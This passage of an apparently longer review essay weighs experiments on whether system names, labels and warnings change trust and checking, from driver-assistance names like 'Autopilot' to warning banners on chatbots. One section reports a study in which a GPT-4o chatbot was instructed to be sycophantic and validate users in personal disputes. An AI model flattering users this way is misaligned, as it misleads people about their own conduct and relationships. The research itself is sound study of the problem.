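The automated decision in Zhou's study hid images from the screener, whereas the driver of a car that steers itself can still see the road and can check on the car at any moment by looking up. Carmakers sell this technology under names as different as "Pilot Assist" and "Autopilot", and a grander name might lead drivers to look up less often.

Most of these systems are at Level 2 of the standard scale of driving automation. The car controls its speed and stays in its lane, but the driver has to watch the road constantly and be ready to take over. At Level 3, the car drives itself under limited conditions, and drivers can look away until the car signals them to take over. At either level, the driver seldom gets a cue to accept or reject. The car gives an alarm when it hands back control, and a driver who doesn't watch the road before then is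 relying on the absence of an alarm.

Early evidence about names came from surveys of what people believe. In *What's In A Name?* (2018), a survey by the American motoring association AAA, 40% of Americans expected systems with names like Autopilot, ProPILOT or Pilot Assist to be able to drive the car by themselves. That figure combines several names, including one with "assist" in it, so it doesn't show how much any one name contributed. *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (Singer and Jenness, 2020) describes a survey by Teoh that compared names. People were more likely to think it safe to do other things at the wheel with a system called "Autopilot" than with Level 2 systems under other names. But people who call an activity safe in a survey may not do it on the road.

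### One Cadillac with two names

Singer and Jenness recruited 90 drivers around Washington, DC, who had never used a Level 2 system, and randomly assigned them to learn about either "DriveAssist" or "AutonoDrive". Both names referred to Super Cruise, in the same 2018 Cadillac with its badges covered. Within each group, some read a short guide, some watched a video and some rode along on a demonstration drive. Everyone then filled in a questionnaire, drove about 31 miles of motorway with the system and filled in another questionnaire.

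Neither version of the training left out important safety information or made false claims, but the name was far from the only difference:

| | "DriveAssist" | "AutonoDrive" |
|---|---|---|
| Emphasis | Limitations and the driver's responsibility | Capabilities and less work for the driver |
| Driver in the photo and video | Hands on lap, near the wheel | Hands behind head, smiling |
| Other activity in the video | Adjusts the climate control | Opens a water bottle with both hands and drinks |
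| Narrator | Neutral, stresses limitations | Energetic, but reads limitations quickly and flatly |
| Demonstrator | Neutral, keeps hands near the wheel | Throws up his hands and vouches for the system |

The researchers compared two marketing presentations that differed in more than the system's name. A picture of a driver leaning back with her hands behind her head could raise expectations of a system whatever it was called.

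The pitch clearly affected people's beliefs. Before the drive, the AutonoDrive group was more confident that the system would avoid a collision in all eight scenarios on the questionnaire, such as a deer walking towards the lane. Super Cruise is not a collision avoidance system, so the group was overconfident. It was also more confident in seven of 18 scenarios about controlling speed and staying in lane. With one-sided tests at the 5% level, chance alone would produce about one such difference in 18. People tend to answer similar questions in similar ways, which weakens this evidence, but a difference in all eight collision scenarios is still hard to attribute to chance.

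The two groups knew about equally well how to operate the system. Only one of 17 questions about switching it on and reading its displays separated them, which is about what chance would produce. On that question, 96% of the DriveAssist group and 76% of the AutonoDrive group knew that the lane lines had to be visible. The two ways of presenting the system mainly changed people's guesses about situations that the training hadn't covered in detail.

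The results for trust were more modest. The AutonoDrive group had more trust in the system to avoid conflicts with other vehicles, but was only marginally more comfortable about the coming drive. Its members also said they were more willing to eat, talk on the phone or drive faster than usual while using the system. All but two of the 90 drivers chose the correct description of their role, which was that they could take their hands and feet off the controls but had to pay attention to the road.

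### What the drive changed

Many of the differences between the groups persisted after the drive and some grew, according to a fact sheet from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2020), which published the study. Singer and Jenness had expected the differences to shrink once participants had used the system. Where confidence in the system's control of the car changed significantly, it rose, even for things the system couldn't do. For example, Super Cruise does not slow down for a tight curve when the driver has set too high a speed, but the share of the DriveAssist group who believed it would slow down rose from 27% to 62%.

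An earlier experiment by Beggiato and Krems (2013), which Singer and Jenness summarise, had given reason to hope that experience would correct drivers' false beliefs. It used adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. Fifty-one people each read one of three descriptions of the system. One was accurate, one left out its problems and one invented problems. After three simulator drives over six weeks, their beliefs had moved towards the truth. Trust fell in the group whose description had left out the problems, and ended up lower than in the other two groups.

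The difference probably comes from what people had a chance to learn. A single drive of about 35 minutes on a quiet motorway gives a system few opportunities to fail, and a driver who sees no failures has some reason to become more confident. In another study by Beggiato and colleagues, drivers gradually forgot limitations they had heard about in training but never encountered on the road. A misleading name could therefore keep influencing drivers for a long time when the failures it hides are rare.

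### Beliefs without a matching change in driving

During the drive, Singer and Jenness recorded where people kept their hands and feet, how much they used the system, how fast they drove and how long they took to retake the wheel when the system unexpectedly handed back control. They did not record where people looked. Super Cruise would have limited any difference in gaze anyway, because it monitors the driver's face and starts a series of alerts when the driver looks away from the road for several seconds. A researcher also sat in the passenger seat and encouraged the driver to think aloud.

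The summary of results mentions differences in driving between the forms of training, but none between the two names. People who had ridden along on the demonstration kept their hands and feet away from the controls the most, and were the least likely to respond promptly when the system handed back control. Yet before the drive, their beliefs about what the system could do were almost the same as those of people who had read the guide or watched the video. The summary would probably have included a large difference in driving between the names, but a smaller one is possible. With 45 people per name, the 95% confidence interval for a difference extends about 0.4 standard deviations on either side of the estimate.

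The form of training changed people's behavior but had little effect on their beliefs, whereas the pitch clearly changed beliefs and had no reported effect on driving. Perhaps people were more willing to let go of the wheel after watching someone else do so without coming to harm. The handover came with a beep and a flashing red light, so it tested compliance with an alarm. Slow responses to it don't show that drivers weren't watching the road, because a driver who is watching can still be slow to react.

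The checking rule shows why a large change in belief may leave behaviour as it was. Suppose a driver cares a million times as much about avoiding a crash as about the effort of a glance, and that a glance always prevents the crash. Looking is then worthwhile whenever it cuts the chance of a crash by more than one in a million. If h is the chance that a hazard comes up before the next glance, and s is the share of hazards that the driver thinks the car can handle, the condition is

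h × (1 − s) > 0.000001.

A driver who thinks the car handles half of all hazards should look when h is above 2 in a million, and one who thinks it handles 90% should look when h is above 10 in a million. Their behavior should differ only when h is between those two values. Real drivers don't do this calculation, and some clearly look away when they shouldn't, but overestimating the car's abilities doesn't by itself mean that a driver looks away at the wrong times.

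One experiment gives more direct evidence about where drivers look, although it did not compare names. Singer and Jenness report that Körber, Baseler and Bengler (2018) gave people in a German driving simulator introductory material that either promoted or lowered their trust in a Level 3 system. People who read the material promoting trust spent more time looking away from the road and instruments at another task. They were also less likely to intervene when the car's performance was questionable, slower to respond in an emergency and more likely to crash. A description can therefore change how much people check. But the researchers wrote this material to influence trust, so it was a much stronger intervention than a new name. Drivers of a Level 3 car are also allowed to look away.

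### The same accuracy as a chance of success or failure

Later experiments have tested descriptions that are easier to match. Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust*, placed 30 people, nearly all of them students, in a simulator in Munich. The simulated car's advice was right 100% of the time for ten of them, 75% for another ten and 50% for the rest. Before each drive, a sentence on a side screen described the system's reliability either positively or negatively. In the 75% group, for example, it described the system as having either "a relatively high chance of driving task success" or the logically equivalent "a relatively low chance of driving task failure".

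Each person completed 16 drives of about a minute in fog, eight with each kind of sentence. They played a word game on the side screen until the car approached a junction. The screen then showed whether the system had detected an obstacle, along with advice to brake or go straight on. They had seven seconds to choose. The junction was empty in half the drives, so the system's only possible error was a false alarm. In the other half, a pedestrian was about to cross, so the only possible error was a miss.

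Accuracy had a large effect on trust, which averaged 4.05 out of 5 with perfect advice, 3.40 at 75% and 3.09 at 50%. The wording had no significant effect on trust (p = 0.092), which averaged 3.56 after the negative sentence and 3.47 after the positive one. The reported statistics imply a 95% confidence interval from about 0.01 in favour of the positive sentence to 0.20 in favour of the negative one, so the effect of wording was at most about a fifth of the difference between perfect and 50% accurate advice. The wording also didn't significantly affect how often people followed the advice, how quickly they responded or how aware of the situation they said they were.

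Li and colleagues didn't record where people looked, but people's success rates allow a rough estimate of how often they looked at the road. In the group whose advice was right half the time, following it blindly would have led to the right choice in 50% of drives, but people chose correctly in about 95%. If they were always right when they looked at the road, and followed the advice or guessed when they didn't, they must have looked in about nine drives out of ten. The same calculation gives a similar figure for the 75% group. In the 50% group, success was about 94% after positive sentences and 95% after negative ones, so there is no sign that the positive wording made people look less.

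It is impossible to tell from people's choices whether the group with perfect advice checked it, because following it blindly and checking it every time lead to the same choice. One woman in that group said she had virtually stopped observing the road by the last few drives. Self-rated awareness was also lowest in that group, at 2.74 out of 5 compared with 3.26 for the least accurate system. The questionnaire covered how complex and changeable the situation seemed as well as how much attention people paid, so part of that gap may reflect an easier drive. Li and colleagues conclude that positive framing and high reliability reduced people's monitoring, but their tests support this only for reliability.

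The comparison of false alarms and misses is hard to interpret because the averages include the group whose system never made an error. Trust was slightly higher in drives with an empty junction (3.57) than in those with a pedestrian (3.46), while self-rated awareness was clearly lower (2.79 against 3.25). With the error-free group included, these figures partly compare empty junctions with junctions where someone is about to step into the road.

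The experiment may also have made the wording easy to ignore. Every participant saw both kinds of sentence repeatedly, and several said afterwards that they hadn't noticed a difference. A name that a driver learns once and associates with one car could have more influence.

Wording can affect how people feel about a message without affecting what they do. In *Effect of Transparency and Message Framing on Drivers’ Subjective Perceptions and Behaviors* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025), 31 drivers took back control of a simulated car after messages such as "Slowing down = fewer collisions" or "Not slowing down = more collisions". The negative messages irritated drivers more and seemed less convincing to them, but drivers took over about equally fast after either kind. The estimated difference was 0.2 seconds, though the data are compatible with the negative messages making drivers up to a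 second faster or half a second slower. Adding that there was an accident ahead cut the average time by 0.9 seconds, but this gave drivers new information about the road, which a change of name would not do.

### Clearer names with reminders attached

A good name might instead help drivers by telling them what their job is. Czupi and Shi (2025), in *Supporting Users’ Understanding of Driving Automation Systems*, tested this with 37 employees of Germany's federal road research institute who did not work in its automotive engineering division. They watched short videos of dashboard displays for seven systems and answered questions about each. Nineteen saw an informative interface and 18 an uninformative one. These are four of the seven systems, with the German names and reminders in translation:

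| Level | Uninformative name | Informative name | Reminder, informative interface only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Premium Cruise | Assisted Mode | Please supervise and correct |
| 2, hands off | Pilot Cruise | Assisted Mode hands-off | Please supervise and correct |
| 3 | Ultimate Pilot | Automated Mode | You may disengage, remain available for takeover |
| 4 | AI Drive | Autonomous Mode | You may fully disengage from traffic |

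People with the informative interface identified their own role correctly 73% of the time, compared with 50% for the other group. The advantage was especially large for the hands-off Level 2 system, the kind that Singer and Jenness's drivers used. The question closest to whether a driver would look away was which activities, such as watching a film or taking a nap, each system allowed. But the groups didn't differ significantly on that question (53% and 44% correct).

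These results can't be attributed to the names, because someone who reads the reminder "Please supervise and correct" can answer a question about their role whatever the system is called. More than half of the informative group said they had used the reminders to answer. The names also differed in language, with the uninformative ones in English, as is common in German car marketing.

When people ranked the names by level of automation, six of the 19 in the informative group got the order right and none of the 18 in the other group did. This result doesn't separate the effect of the names from that of the reminders, because the informative group had read both by then. That group also ranked the systems' icons better, with 15 correct answers to the other group's 8. Both groups had seen identical icons, so what the informative group learned from the names and reminders together also helped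 them rank the icons.

To separate the effect of the names from that of the reminders, Czupi and Shi would need one group with informative names and no reminders, and another with uninformative names and the same reminders. Two of their seven systems, both for remote operation, had no reminder in either interface. Comparing those two alone would come closer to testing the names, but the pooled scores combine them with the other five. Nobody drove a car in this study, which Czupi and Shi ran to prepare for a larger one on the road.

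### The case over "Autopilot"

On 16 December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted a judge's finding that Tesla's use of "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" was misleading and broke state law, according to the DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The DMV permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of "Autopilot" or have its dealer licence suspended. The DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirms that Tesla avoided suspension by dropping the word from its California marketing. The decision rested on the advertising claim. Electrek's *FSD false advertising case* reports that the judge considered Tesla's marketing and surveys of how people understood it, and concluded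 that a reasonable person could think a car on Autopilot doesn't need their constant attention. This is evidence of what people believed, and neither DMV announcement mentions any measurement of how drivers behaved. Tesla objected that no customer had come forward with a problem, according to Insurance Journal's *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold* (2025), and it has since gone to court to overturn the ruling.

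In a separate investigation, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, analysed crashes involving Autopilot and found evidence that Tesla's system for keeping drivers engaged was weak. In December 2023 Tesla filed a recall to improve its warnings to drivers and reduce confusion about which mode the car was in. Crash records can show that drivers weren't paying attention, but they can't show whether drivers would have watched the road more if the system had a different name, because every car in the investigation had a system called Autopilot.

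## Labels and warnings on AI systems

Renaming a car's driving system means changing badges, manuals and advertising, but a chatbot's operator can change its description with one line of text above the chat. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested three such lines in a preregistered experiment with 2,610 people. Their chatbot was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. The stronger warnings made people trust it slightly less but had little effect on how far they went along with it.

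### A warning above a flattering chatbot

Each participant had been in a real dispute with someone, for example over leaving a person out or interfering in their business. They discussed it with the chatbot in a live conversation of eight turns. The chatbot ran on a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with instructions to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable. The researchers randomly assigned people to four conditions, which differed only in the banner that stayed above the chat:

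| Condition | Banner |
|---|---|
| No label | None |
| Basic | "This chatbot is AI, not human." |
| Sycophancy | Says that the chatbot is AI and may agree with users even when they are wrong |
| Impact | The sycophancy warning, plus a statement that such agreement has harmed people's relationships and well-being |

Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot and how right they had been in the dispute. They also rated whether they should apologise, do something to make things better or change something about themselves.

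The basic label had no detectable effect on any rating, probably because people already knew they were talking to an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports another experiment, in which 98% of participants who saw no label still said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot. About 30% of them falsely remembered seeing an AI label.

The two stronger warnings lowered people's trust in the chatbot's morals by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations and their trust in its performance by 0.11. People also rated it as less objective and were less inclined to use it again. But they felt about as understood and validated as before, and neither warning significantly changed how right they thought they had been or how willing they were to repair the relationship.

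Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see the AI without reducing its influence, but their figures support a weaker claim. The impact warning significantly lowered trust in the chatbot's performance, by 0.11 standard deviations. It also lowered people's belief that they had been right by 0.09 standard deviations, but this effect was not significant. With about 650 people per condition, the experiment can't distinguish two effects so close in size.

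The researchers had also decided to conclude that a label made no meaningful difference only if the 95% confidence interval excluded an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations or more. For people's belief that they had been right, the intervals reach 0.19 for the sycophancy warning and 0.20 for the impact warning, so neither warning meets this criterion. For willingness to repair the relationship, the impact warning meets it and the sycophancy warning narrowly fails. A small benefit is therefore still possible.

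All four groups talked to the same sycophantic chatbot, so the experiment doesn't show how much its flattery influenced people. If that influence was small, even a warning that removed it completely would have had only a small effect.

The paper classes the answers about being right and making amends as behavioural outcomes, but they are ratings too. Someone who agrees that they should apologise may never do so. The researchers also didn't record whether anyone checked the chatbot's advice, for example by asking a friend who saw the dispute.

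Unlike a name, a warning about sycophancy also informs users which answers to doubt, namely those that favor their side. "This chatbot is AI" is closer to a plain label, and it had no measurable effect.

Some disclosures do seem to reduce an AI's influence. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* compared no label, an AI label and a disclosure of the chatbot's persuasive intent, with about 500 people in each group. According to its subtitle, disclosing the intent reduced persuasion. This need not contradict the banner experiment, because people warned that a chatbot is meant to change their mind about a policy can defend the opinion they already hold, without having to give up a pleasant opinion of themselves as they would if they accepted that a chatbot was flattering them.

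### "Trustworthy", "reliable" and a recipe for tiramisu

Other experiments have varied how an AI is described without having participants use it. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable* (2025), Dorsch and Deroy randomly assigned 478 people to read a definition of either "trustworthy AI" or "reliable AI". Participants then read three short scenarios in which an AI with that label helped a driver with planning, parking or steering. They rated how accountable and blameworthy the AI was and how confident they would feel driving, or learning to drive, with it. The two groups' averages differed by less than 0.1 points on a five-point scale, and none of the differences was significant.

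The groups also rated eight general statements about AI in cars, and differed on two. The "trustworthy" group agreed more that such AI would be easy to learn to use (p = 0.048) and that it cares about people's well-being (p = 0.003). With eight tests, the first difference is only weak evidence. The second is stronger, but the word "trustworthy" may not have caused it. Participants had just read in the definition that trustworthy AI "should care about ethical norms", and they may have repeated this, as Dorsch and Deroy acknowledge.

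Guidi, Reina and colleagues (2025), in *The Influence of Framing, Domain and Task Type on Trust in AI*, gave each of 280 Italian participants one of three texts. One told the history of AI, which the researchers call a human-centred narrative. Another described AI's technical abilities, and the third was a recipe for tiramisu. Participants then imagined using six AI systems, two each for medicine, insurance and personal relationships. On seven-point scales, they rated how much they trusted each system, how willing they were to follow its recommendations, how likely they were to recommend it and how willing they were to tell others they used it.

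The texts had no significant effect on any of the four ratings. Willingness to comply averaged 4.51 after the technical text, 4.25 after the history and 4.30 after the recipe. Participants only said how willing they would be to comply in an imagined situation, whereas compliance in the alarm experiments means acting on a cue.

The AI's purpose affected ratings far more than the text people read. People rated the insurance systems highest and the relationship systems lowest. Part of the difference between the two effects comes from the design, because each person could compare all three uses but read only one text. The technical text was also the hardest to understand and the least interesting, which may have weakened its effect. Still, the result resembles a suspected effect in the cancer and tissue experiment, where the cover story may have mattered more than the aid's name.

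### When people had to choose

In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) recorded the choices of 131 participants who classified 216 images, such as photographs and AI-generated fakes, first alone and later with advice from a supposed AI. The researchers told all participants that the AI was very good but made some errors. They also told one of the two groups to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on it. The advice's accuracy started at about 90%, fell in steps to 45% and then returned to 90%.

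The cautioned group accepted 76.8% of the advice and the other group 77.8%. When the advice was wrong, they accepted 44% and 46% of it, respectively. The caution therefore protected people very little from bad advice, and they benefited slightly less from good advice. Peters and Scharlau report a Bayes factor of about 14 to 1 in favour of no difference in acceptance. This overstates the certainty because the calculation treats more than 28,000 decisions by 131 people as independent.

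Peters and Scharlau compare their instruction to the disclaimers on chatbots. In a survey, *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), respondents disliked vague notices such as "AI can make mistakes" and preferred direct advice such as "double-check for accuracy". But the image experiment suggests that people may like a sentence and still not act on it. How often people see the message could also matter. Peters and Scharlau gave theirs once, before the task, but they cite an experiment by Bo and colleagues (2024) in which a disclaimer that stayed on screen did reduce over-reliance.

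In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) asked 149 people in India and the United States to write short personal texts with an AI that suggested wording. Some first saw a chart of the AI's supposed values, based on GPT-4o's answers to 15 questions from the World Values Survey. Seeing the chart reduced the proportion of the final text that came from the AI by an average of 20%.

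Most of the AI's suggestions were neutral towards the values on the chart, so people were probably reacting more to the description than to anything they noticed in the suggestions. They could also easily act on the description by writing more themselves. A personal story has no correct wording to check against, so a smaller AI share of the text doesn't mean anyone examined the suggestions more closely.

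The outcomes of these five experiments compare as follows:

| Experiment | What varied | Ratings | Choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Banner above the chat | Trust, being right, willingness to make amends | None |
| Dorsch and Deroy | "Trustworthy" or "reliable", with a definition | Blame, confidence, acceptance | None |
| Guidi and colleagues | Text about AI | Trust, compliance, recommending, disclosing | None |
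| Peters and Scharlau | Instruction to be cautious | Trust, distrust | Accepting or rejecting advice |
| Gao and colleagues | Chart of the AI's values | None on reliance | How much AI text to keep |

None of them counted checks.

### What people say about checking and what they do

In a survey reported in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 94.7% of respondents said they verified some chatbot answers but not all. Only 39 said they never did and 14 said they always did, which implies about 1,000 respondents. "Some of the time" could mean once a day or once a year, so measuring how much people check requires a record of their behaviour.

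In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with an answer from a chatbot that was right half the time. One group had a neutral chatbot, and the other had a warm one that gave the same answers but opened with "Amazing question!" and added emojis and emotional words. Participants could search the web, and a browser extension logged the pages they visited.

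Checking depended mainly on the person. 82 people opened at least one non-AI web page for every one of the six questions, while 63 never opened one. Whether the chatbot was right made no detectable difference to how much people checked. Participants may have checked more than they would in ordinary life, because they had installed a tracker and had a search button beside the chatbot.

Warmth had no significant effect on whether people opened other pages. For ordinary websites, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4 standard deviations less checking to 0.2 more, so a moderate effect is still possible. When the chatbot was wrong, however, warmth roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with it (p = 0.03). A researcher who had recorded only agreement might have concluded that warmth made people check less, although the logs show no clear sign of this. The effect on agreement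 is also uncertain, because it wasn't significant across all the answers combined.

People who trusted chatbots more checked them less, and the relationship was strong. But Yazan and colleagues asked about trust after the task, when people who checked had just seen the chatbot make mistakes. This may have lowered their ratings, so low trust could be a result of checking as well as a cause of it. In the chemical plant, stated trust explained very little of how people responded to alarms.

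Users can also check a system they trust. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) reports that many users describe checking as a habit rather than a response to doubt. One said that they usually trusted the chatbot when they had given it all the necessary data. A label that lowers trust would give people who check out of habit no reason to change how often they do it.

In the image experiment, trust fell when the advice got worse and did not recover when the advice improved, according to the results section. But people's accuracy with the advice returned to its earlier level, which suggests that they were using it as before while saying that they trusted it less. The abstract reports that trust rose when the advice got worse, apparently by mistake.

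### "I'm not sure"

Some chatbots mark doubtful answers with a phrase such as "I'm not sure". In *Keeping Agents Honest*, Asisof, Sou and Nißen (2026) studied these phrases in an online experiment with 196 people and a field study with 145. They argue that the phrases motivate users to verify answers and report positive effects on user experience. Their abstract doesn't include verification rates with and without the phrases, so the size of any effect on checking is unclear.

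A label describes the whole system, so it can't show users which answers to check. A phrase like "I'm not sure" on a particular answer can help with that, as the extra messages of a graded alarm do, if the marked answers are wrong more often than the rest. If the phrase appeared on every answer, or on random ones, it would be no more useful than the label.

Asisof and colleagues also found that people who verified answers through the agent's explanations reported a more seamless experience, but less trust and reliance, than people who checked the sources. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), by contrast, AI-written explanations increased trust and reliance compared with the source document alone, and people with the explanations caught fewer of the AI's errors. If people in the first study chose how to verify, the results may differ because those who already doubted the agent were the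 ones who asked it to explain itself.

### The same AI as a tool or a partner

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured how often people check the same AI when it is called an "assistant", "copilot", "agent", "tool" or "monitor". Langer and colleagues compared the terms "algorithm", "computer program" and "AI" in work published in 2022.

The closest recent study is a pilot with 12 children aged eight to ten. In *Do You Trust It... or Check It?*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) built a biology game in which an AI made partly correct suggestions. The suggestions were the same in every condition, but the AI talked like a friendly partner, a neutral tool or a mixture of the two. At a set point in the game, children could accept a suggestion, question it or look for evidence, and the software logged their choice.

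All four children with the partner-like AI questioned it. With the tool-like AI, two looked for evidence, one questioned it and two made no choice. Those counts add up to five children, but the group should have had four, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. Liu and colleagues suggest that the tool-like style encouraged looking for evidence. But even if style made no difference, the two children who looked for evidence would both end up in the tool-like group by chance more than a quarter of the time. The researchers describe the results as preliminary. They varied how the AI spoke, not just what it was called.

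Studies of whether warnings change how people check AI systems are scarce partly because of what researchers choose to measure. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* sorts earlier experiments by whether they focused on scepticism, verification or reliance. It lists two experiments that tested disclaimers, one on law school admission questions and one on misinformation, under reliance alone.

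### From two lights to a paragraph

Even if the word "assistant" had a known effect on how people check red and green lights, the effect might not carry over to written answers. A light has a PPV that an operator can learn by counting. A written answer may contain many claims, and its accuracy depends on how one counts them. If an answer makes ten independent claims and each has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is

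0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%.

Users rarely see either figure. They also can't easily learn either one from experience, since one day's questions may be much harder than the next day's. A label's effect on first impressions could therefore last longer with a chatbot than with a light that gives a hundred right or wrong cues in 13 minutes.

An unreliable written answer also leaves the user worse off than an unreliable light. If a red light is wrong nine times in ten, an operator can do the opposite of what it indicates and be right 90% of the time. But if a chatbot is right 10% of the time on a question with four possible answers, and the other three are equally likely, each of those has a 30% chance of being right, so the user's best guess is still wrong 70% of the time. A perfect check removes that 70% risk of error, compared with a 10% risk for a chatbot that is right 90% of the time. It is therefore sensible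 to check the worse chatbot more often, and commission bias or a fear of misses isn't needed to explain why people do.

Checks also differ in how long they take and how reliable they are. The heat image in the chemical plant took eight seconds and was always right. Following a chatbot's link may take about as long, but repeating a calculation can take an hour, and either may leave the answer uncertain. Yazan and colleagues picked questions on which online sources conflict or mislead. One question was which global investment firm had committed a $5 billion fund to India in 2025, when none had. A search turns up similar investments, but it can't easily show that no firm fits the description. In their experiment, visiting ordinary websites was not associated with more correct answers. Only 1% of those visits came through the chatbot's own links, although users in *Verification Without Distrust*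 named sources as most likely to give them confidence without double-checking.

A light can make only two kinds of error, a false alarm or a miss, but a written answer can contain a wrong sum, an invented reference or an outdated fact, or leave out something important. These errors need different checks. Looking up every reference, for example, won't reveal an omission. A sycophantic answer can also mislead someone about their part in an argument without stating anything false. The checking rule therefore applies to each claim separately, because claims differ in how likely they are to be wrong, how much an error would matter and how much effort they take to check. Users can't tell from a name for the whole system which claim to check first. The experiments with lights apply most directly to AI systems that also choose between two answers, like the image classifier that Peters and Scharlau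 simulated.
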